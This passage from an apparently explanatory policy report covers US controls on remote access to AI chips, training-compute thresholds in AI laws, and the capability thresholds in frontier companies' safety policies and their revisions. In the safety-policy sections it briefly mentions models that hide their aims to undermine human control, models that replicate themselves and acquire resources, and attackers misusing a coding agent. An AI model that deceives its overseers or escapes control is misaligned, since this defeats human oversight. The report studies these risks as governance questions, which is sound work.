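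Chinese companies did a lot of business this way. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gained access through a Singaporean subsidiary to more than 2,000 B200s in a Norwegian data centre run by the British company Nscale, according to Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. The subsidiary provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Tencent reportedly agreed to pay Oracle about $7 billion over five years to rent 100,000 AI chips in Southeast Asia. Neither company said which chips, according to Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*.

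It was harder for Chinese companies to buy chips for use abroad than to rent them. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips even for subsidiaries in other countries, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports. The January rule also kept the presumption of refusal for subsidiaries outside China. A Chinese company was therefore more likely to get a licence to buy H200s for use in Shanghai than in Malaysia, though it could rent them in Malaysia without a licence.

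By November 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill against remote access, and Chinese companies were hurrying to secure computing capacity abroad before access was cut off, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026).

### November 2026: counting the computing power of a data centre

The Bureau of Industry and Security began to restrict remote access to advanced chips on 19 November, when its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs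 the licence.

"Significant" means a combined rating of more than 12,000,000 TPP across all the chips involved, according to both Wiley and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 is rated at 15,832 TPP, so about 758 of them reach the limit, as do about 333 B200s. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway would total 72 million TPP, six times the limit.

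BIS had used aggregate TPP before. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have given many countries a quota of 790,000,000 TPP (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*), or about 50,000 H200s. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally repeals it, including its control on model weights.

Designers gain little from changing a chip under an aggregate limit. If Nvidia halved each chip's TPP, a data centre could supply twice as many chips before reaching the 12 million limit, and their total TPP would be the same. But the limit doesn't count memory or interconnect bandwidth, and the rule doesn't cover chips too weak for the control list.

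The size of the limit makes more sense for training models than for running them. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H200s would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for its most heavily regulated models. But the same chips could run a finished model for a great many users.

Customers may also be able to stay under the limit by renting from several suppliers. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company that rented 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators would apparently not exceed it. The company would have trouble training one large model across ten sites, but could easily spread users' questions across them, much as the owners of networked workstations could split up a problem under the CTP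 rules.

The rule also has an exception based on purpose. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online, do not count, because BIS does not consider them a comparable threat to national security. These systems can run on the same chips as a language model, so a data centre has to know what its customers are using the chips for. BIS requires robust checks on customers and their owners, but a customer can change its software much more easily than it can move its headquarters.

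The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control a logical extension of the old ones. It argues that a company can train a model for weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation just as well on rented chips as on its own. The rule adds a licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted. It exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

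Industry objects to the rule partly on grounds of fairness. Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements contestable, and BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014 support that view. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled in the rule's first weeks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

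Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip controls a failure in May 2025, saying they had strengthened Chinese competitors. The 390,000 figure for Chinese production suggests that those competitors were still far from meeting demand in 2026, but it does not show how fast they would have grown without the controls.

No choice of measure can solve smuggling. SemiAnalysis estimated that restricted Nvidia chips that together drew more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China. In late November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, and six affiliates on its Entity List of restricted buyers because it was concerned that they had diverted AI chips to China. Even listing a company by name may leave a gap for lower-performance chips, according to Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

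## Training compute as a stand-in for capability in AI laws

The November 2026 chip rule measures the computing power that a data centre supplies to its customers, whereas laws on AI models mostly count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer used to train a model. Authorities in the United States, the EU and South Korea have set thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Ten thousand H200 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed would take almost ten months to perform 10^26 operations.

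Lawmakers wanted rules for the most capable models, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers do know roughly how much computation they will use to train it, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the EU's Joint Research Centre, lists other advantages. Cloud companies could help check the amount of computation without learning how a developer trains its models. Computation is expensive, so a threshold mostly affects companies with a lot of money. The amount used also predicts performance to some degree. In data on 231 language models, those trained with more computation were generally better at predicting text.

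The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute to identify general-purpose models, partly because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. The Commission also considered listing the abilities that make a model "general-purpose" but decided that no precise list was feasible.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

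| Rule | Threshold | Other conditions | Duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None, until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None, but the Commission can add models below the line | Model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
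| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Transparency and incident reports; large companies also publish a safety framework | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and incident reports | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | The most advanced technology, and a significant potential effect on life, safety or basic rights | Risk assessment and mitigation, reported to the government | Took effect in January 2026 |

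The repealed AI Diffusion Rule also used 10^26 to identify the models whose weights it controlled, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the others and has a different legal effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that exceeding it is sufficient but not necessary for a model to fall in the "systemic risk" category, because the Commission can also add models below the threshold. Under the interim test in the US order, by contrast, a general-purpose model was covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The EU also lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced and poses no systemic risk. The provider has to comply while the Commission considers the argument, and cannot base the argument on safeguards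 it has added or plans to add.

The extra conditions in the newer laws all narrow their coverage. Under California's SB 53, any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious incidents, but only developers with large revenues must publish a safety framework. New York's legislature first passed a bill that set a minimum training cost of $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, if the computation cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's.

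The Commission uses a second, lower threshold to decide which models are general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission treats this threshold as only an indication. For example, a model that used 10^24 operations but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

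### Two ways to estimate training compute

The parameter method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

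Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is almost four times the EU's threshold and well under the American one. Erben and colleagues compare this result with a fuller calculation, which allows for the extra work of processing long texts and gives 4.06 × 10^25. The short formula's result is about 6 percent lower.

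Many newer models are "sparse", meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token, so P includes only the active ones. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all its parameters would give about 6 × 10^25.

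Training compute also differs from model size. One of the eight unnamed small models in the Commission's guidelines has only 600 million parameters but exceeds 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below that threshold because its developer used only 3.3 trillion tokens.

The hardware method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

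N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the share of that speed the developer achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s for the same Llama model. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 40 percent utilisation, the total is about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, roughly 16 percent more than the parameter method gives.

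Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both estimates and that the geometric mean determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. The Commission instead lets providers choose a method and accepts an error of up to 30 percent. An error of that size matters only for models close to the threshold.

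Unlike the TPP rating in the chip rules, the Commission's method counts every operation equally, whatever its bit length. Under the AI Act, a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore record twice as many operations in the same time on the same chips. Counting this way makes sense for a measure of capability, because bit length has little effect on how good the model is, at least at the lengths developers commonly use.

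### What goes into the total

The preamble to the AI Act says that cumulative compute includes compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text), fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The Commission turned this into a general rule, with examples of what counts and what doesn't.

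| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| All computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Training the parent model in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
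| | Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something |

The exclusion for parent models can greatly reduce a new model's compute total. Suppose a company has a model that took 10^26 operations to train and uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Using it to write a trillion tokens of private training text takes about 4 × 10^23 operations. The company then trains a new model with 20 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, including that text, which takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The new model's total is 1.6 × 10^24, less than a sixth of the EU's threshold, although much of its ability may come from a parent trained with ten times the threshold.

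A practical reason for the exclusion is that, according to Erben and colleagues, nobody can reliably work out how much a parent model's training compute adds to the abilities of the model that learned from it. Counting all of that compute would also put every small model distilled from a large one into the strictest category, however limited its abilities.

The Commission and the study count compute differently for combined models. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one larger model, the Commission's rule apparently gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, because combining models adds less ability than the summed compute suggests. They acknowledge that this default could let a developer hide computation.

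A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently use enough compute to meet the rule's condition and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

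Much smaller modifications can change what a model does. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of fine-tuning took Meta about 1 percent of Llama's pre-training compute. The Allen Institute for AI built its Tülu 405B on the same model. One stage of its training, on pairs of better and worse answers, took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain was modest, but Erben and colleagues note that techniques that use so little compute can improve particular abilities much more, including ones that matter for systemic risk.

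### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Suppose the largest training run today uses C₀ operations and the record grows by a factor of g every year. After t years it is C₀ × g^t. Setting this equal to the threshold T and solving for t gives the time until the record reaches the threshold:

t = ln(T / C₀) / ln(g)

If training compute grows fourfold a year, a threshold set at ten times the compute of the largest training run lasts ln(10) / ln(4), or about 1.7 years. *Trends in AI* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, puts growth for the leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold.

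| Threshold's distance above the largest run | Fourfold growth | Fivefold growth | Sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 years | 0.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 10 times | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 3.3 years | 2.9 years | 2.6 years |

At the current rate, raising a threshold tenfold therefore delays when models reach it by less than a year and a half. Growth in training compute may slow, since about a third of the growth since 2018 has come from longer training runs, which cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI thinks this could reduce growth after 2027, unless developers compensate by using more chips.

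The threshold in the US order shows how rough the formula is. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate. At fivefold growth a year, the record should have reached the order's threshold of 10^26 about a year later. The first model known to exceed it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4. But Grok-3 used about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so growth over the whole period still averaged about fivefold a year. The record rises in jumps, and a single company's decision can change when it crosses a threshold.

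Some models already exceed the compute thresholds in all these laws, so the useful question is how many do. GPT-4 had passed the EU's threshold before negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and Grok-3 had passed California's threshold of 10^26 operations seven months before the state enacted SB 53. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates that Anthropic's Mythos used about 10^27.

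Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thinks are probably below that threshold but cannot rule out. Its list stops in mid-2025, so the number must be higher by now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80) and over 200 by 2030. These figures do not count fine-tuned versions separately.

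Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best if it covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because regulators can examine only a limited number. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, since the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Under Epoch AI's median projection, even the higher threshold would cover more than 20 models by the start of 2027. The Commission can change the threshold, which Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing twice a year.

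As training gets more efficient, however, a regulator who wants to keep covering a given ability has to lower the threshold, which brings in many more models. A single threshold cannot rise with the frontier and also fall to keep covering a given dangerous ability.

### How well compute tracks capability

Before reasoning models, the relationship between training compute and capability was fairly close. When developers had not published enough detail about a model, Epoch AI estimated its training compute from its test scores. For models whose training compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model at 10^24 from one at 10^26, but not to determine whether a model at 8 × 10^24 is above or below the threshold. Epoch AI also compared only models of roughly similar efficiency and did not use the method on reasoning models,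 because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

Reasoning models differ because their developers follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for later training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a developer that spends $2 million on later training needs only $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million.

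OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 at coding and many other useful tasks, though it probably took less compute to train. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Yet progress sped up. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

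This gap may close, because reinforcement learning counts towards the total under the EU's and California's rules. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reported Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that the reasoning phase of training typically took 10^23 to 10^24 operations, and that this amount was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, the reasoning phase would soon use as much compute as pre-training, and better models would again need more total compute. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 for this reason.

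Training compute leaves out the computation a model uses to answer, which is a more lasting problem for the proxy. A reasoning model usually does better on hard problems if it has longer to work on them, and a developer can give it more time after release without retraining it. A customer who runs hundreds of copies on one task may also get results that no test of a single copy would have predicted. The capacity for this kind of work is growing fast, with Epoch AI's *Data Insights* putting the growth in computing capacity for AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year as of November 2026.

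Small models also catch up with older large ones. In an example from Erben and colleagues, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to get 80 percent of the answers right on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Researchers later used well-chosen synthetic data to raise the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 percent, with about 2 percent more training compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63 percent. Such results exaggerate the trend, since the researchers trained the models for one kind of problem and small models still reason less flexibly across subjects.

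Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models that run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less. One reason is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from good reasoning written out by a leading model, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains. Training a model of that size, with 30 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations. The model would be well under the EU's threshold even if it matched one from a year earlier that was over it.

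Estimates of the overall speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a developer can match a model that took 10^26 operations with one that took 10^25 after about two years. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, another LessWrong post, arrives at 44-fold a year in one of its analyses, which would shorten the wait to about seven months. The post infers this rate from test scores and partly uncertain compute figures, so it is weak evidence for any exact number. But either wait is short compared with the time it takes to amend a statute.

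High compute does not guarantee a better model either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. For a safety rule, overestimating a model in this way is the less serious error, because it leads to extra tests for a model that was among the best anyway.

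Training compute still separates the leading models of a given year from the great majority of other models from that year. It is much less reliable for comparing models from different years, or for ranking models whose training compute differs by less than a factor of ten. A fixed legal threshold relies on comparing models across years, because the same number applies to a model from 2023 and one from 2027.

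### A first filter, or a different trigger

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach at present. Defenders of compute thresholds can accept an imperfect proxy if the threshold only decides which models get closer scrutiny. A model above the threshold is still allowed, but its developer has to test it, manage its risks and report on them.

A compute threshold gives regulators earlier warning than a capability test can. EU providers must estimate their total training compute before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10^25 floating-point operations. Erben and colleagues expect developers to know this for sure one to three weeks before training starts. But the notice contains little about risk, because there is no model to examine yet.

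The training compute figure is easier to check than most, but regulators still depend heavily on the developer's own report. They can compare the two estimates or look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Cloud companies' records would be the best independent evidence, but about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators access to those records.

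A filter also needs a way to cover the models it misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate models below the threshold. California's definition has no such provision, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside SB 53 however dangerous it is. The case for compute as a first filter is therefore much stronger in the EU than in California.

One alternative is to base the duties on the company. Besides the final training run, companies use a great deal of computation for experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* covers only three companies, as Epoch AI acknowledges. They are OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose figures come from documents they published when they listed their shares. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's annual spending on computation for research and development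 rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A trigger based on that spending would have reflected the increase, while one based on the computation used to train a single model would not.

A company-level trigger is also harder to avoid by splitting a training run or distilling a smaller model. Legislators could base it on revenue, which is easy to audit, but a laboratory funded by investors may train a very powerful model before it has sold anything. Research spending is more relevant, though companies have some freedom in what they label as research. Neither figure shows which of a company's models need testing, and a firm with a large research budget may release dozens of harmless ones.

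SB 53 uses revenue differently, applying its heaviest duties only to developers that have both a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million. The revenue condition spares smaller companies, but it doesn't catch a rich company's efficient model that falls below the compute threshold. Legislators who wanted a company-level test to make up for the compute threshold's weaknesses would have to make it an alternative to the threshold.

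The other option is to define the dangerous ability itself and test for it. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon would then be covered however efficiently it was trained, whether that took 10^24 operations or 10^27. But this trigger comes after training, when someone may already have stolen the weights or the developer may already be using the model internally, and it depends on tests that can miss what a model is able to do. Legislators who want both notice before training and coverage of efficient models need a compute trigger to determine who must report early and a capability trigger to determine which models need the strictest safeguards.

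## Capability thresholds written in words: company safety policies

AI companies were writing capability triggers before any law required them to. Anthropic published the first set in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In these documents, known as frontier safety policies, each company names a dangerous ability, describes the level at which it would be dangerous enough to require action, and says which safeguards a model needs once it reaches that level.

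Weapons are the standard example of a capability threshold written in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has a threshold for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic maintains protections for such models called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Some of them limit what users can do. For example, separate programs called classifiers recognise and block dangerous conversations. Others protect the model's weights from theft, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the classifiers.

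The policies allow a company to sell a model that has crossed a capability threshold, provided the safeguards work. They differ most, and have changed most, on what the company must do if the safeguards are not ready.

### The words that carry the weight

The table compares Anthropic's thresholds with those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. The table shows only High, the level at which a model needs safeguards before release.

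| Company | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | No threshold | "Fully substitute" for all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or double the rate of AI progress |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating them against "reasonably hardened targets" | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
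| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Give "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause the same level of expected harm | Have been used in AI development, with the result that progress accelerates substantially |

None of the companies says how much help is "significant" or "meaningful", but they are more definite about who receives it. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so a physics graduate counts. OpenAI's novice has a basic *relevant* background, which might exclude a physics graduate. OpenAI's threshold also requires only that the novice can create the threat, while Anthropic's mentions deployment as well. A model that could coach a chemistry graduate through making a known nerve agent, but not through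 dispersing it, would therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but arguably not Anthropic's.

Under Google DeepMind's wording, whether a model crosses the threshold depends on expected harm, which rises with the number of people who would try an attack, the chance that the model's help makes them succeed, and the number of victims. A model could therefore cross the threshold without improving if more people became willing to use it as a weapon.

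OpenAI's cyberattack threshold depends heavily on the phrase "reasonably hardened". Most companies have some defences, and the word "reasonably" leaves OpenAI to decide whether an ordinary corporate network qualifies. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though attackers used the company's own coding agent in 2025. The October 2024 version of the policy listed cyber operations only as a capability that Anthropic would investigate.

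The companies' thresholds differ most on automated research. A good assistant would meet OpenAI's High level. Anthropic's first test requires models that could replace its "entire set" of research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, so a model that could do every job but one would not meet it. Anthropic's second test is therefore likely to apply sooner. It is met if AI progress is running at twice its normal rate, plausibly because AI is automating research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

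In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally improve threefold in a year, which together give a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

This is harder to reach than it sounds. If AI doubled only the pace at which methods improve, they would improve by a factor of 3² = 9 in a year while computing power still tripled. The combined gain would be 27, and ln(27) / ln(9) = 1.5, so progress would be one and a half times as fast as normal. To reach 81, methods would have to improve by a factor of 27, which is three normal years' improvement in one. DeepMind's policy of May 2024 gave a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress as its example of a significant acceleration, which is equivalent to Anthropic's threshold on Anthropic's illustrative figures.

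### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic records its changes in more detail than the other two companies, both in the policy and on an updates page that lists every version (Anthropic, 2026). The table gives the main changes to thresholds and the promises attached to them.

| Date | Change | Effect on the line | Reason given | Models at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Autonomous replication leads to more testing instead of stronger safeguards | Disappeared as a trigger | The ability, at the level first considered, did not need ASL-3 | A new Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a week later |
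| October 2024 | Threshold for advancing AI research | Added | Fast progress could outpace the company's ability to assess risks | The same |
| March 2025 | Research threshold becomes two: automating entry-level work, and dramatic acceleration | Split | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Claude Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3, came out in May |
| March 2025 | Promise to define each level's tests before building models of the level below | Disappeared | Abilities do not come in discrete levels | The same |
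| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Threshold unchanged, safeguard fell | The main weapons threat was many users getting round the safeguards, not theft | Opus 4 came out eight days later |
| February 2026 | Entry-level research no longer a threshold | Rose | Part of a complete rewrite | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had found the line hard to rule out for Opus 4.6 |
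| July 2026 | Faster research does not count if it only offsets a slowdown elsewhere | Rose, or became clearer | The threshold was meant to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement | The next risk report covered models as of 15 July, a week later |

The threshold for helping amateurs make weapons has been the most stable. Its words about significant help and basic backgrounds were the same in July 2026 as in October 2024, but it covered fewer weapons. In October 2024 it covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By July 2026 it covered only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

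A second weapons threshold, for more expert users, changed more. In March 2025 it covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Since a revision in May 2026, it has covered models that can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whose skills a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The revision lowered the threshold in one respect, because such a team is much smaller than a state programme, but it also required the weapon to be novel and capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic said the revision would better track the threat it was worried about.

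Other parts of the policy became less specific. The 2023 version named tests in advance, but the October 2024 version instead required Anthropic to make a case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In 2026 Anthropic also stopped listing the controls that future models would need and instead asked for a "strong argument" that the risk was contained.

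### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower in every category once safeguards were in place.

The version of 15 April 2025 removed persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would address it through its terms of service, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring of use after release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if its harm would be immediate or impossible to repair. Persuasion fits these criteria badly because it usually works gradually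 and people can change their minds back.

The revision came at an awkward time, the day before OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3. In 2024, OpenAI had rated both GPT-4o and o1 medium for persuasion, the highest rating the old rules allowed for release.

The April version also moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics, where it triggers no safeguards, and dropped the low and medium ratings. Fortune presented the end of these ratings as a loosening, since OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, but the change is partly relabelling. OpenAI used to decide on release by rating a model with its safeguards in place. High now describes the ability itself, and OpenAI then has to show that safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

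The weak point is specifying how much protection is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the new structure more sensible but objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that the framework applies only to specific dangers that somebody has already named and can measure.

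### Google DeepMind's three revisions

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The first covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. The first version's autonomy threshold described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself.

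A revision in February 2025 replaced that threshold with levels for deceptive alignment, the danger that a model might hide its aims and undermine human control. It also removed the figure of threefold faster algorithmic progress, leaving only the word "substantially" to describe how much faster progress must be.

DeepMind added a number to its cyberattack threshold and later removed it. In February 2025, a model met the threshold if its help could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. That spring, DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level for this threshold. In September, it replaced the factor of ten with "sufficient uplift" for severe expected harm. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest treatment. The new wording is closer to what people fear about cyberattacks,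 but outsiders could at least have tried to check whether a model cut costs tenfold.

DeepMind also added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion. In April 2026 it introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, alongside its critical levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new levels an improvement. It also notes that DeepMind merged the misalignment and machine learning research domains, and that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement with little external accountability.

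### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such protections.

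The rewrite of 24 February 2026 ended that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". It kept some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do.

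For automated AI research, Anthropic's plans differ widely from its recommendations. It recommends that a developer whose models cross that threshold have security at about SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. SL4 is meant to stop most operations by the best state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, log and analyse all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment and publish the results.

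One defence of the change is that the old commitment was always weaker than it looked. Anthropic could amend the policy at any time, and earlier versions let it relax the safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But competition was not new in 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-4 six months before Anthropic made the promise, and a commitment to pause matters only when the company has something to lose by pausing.

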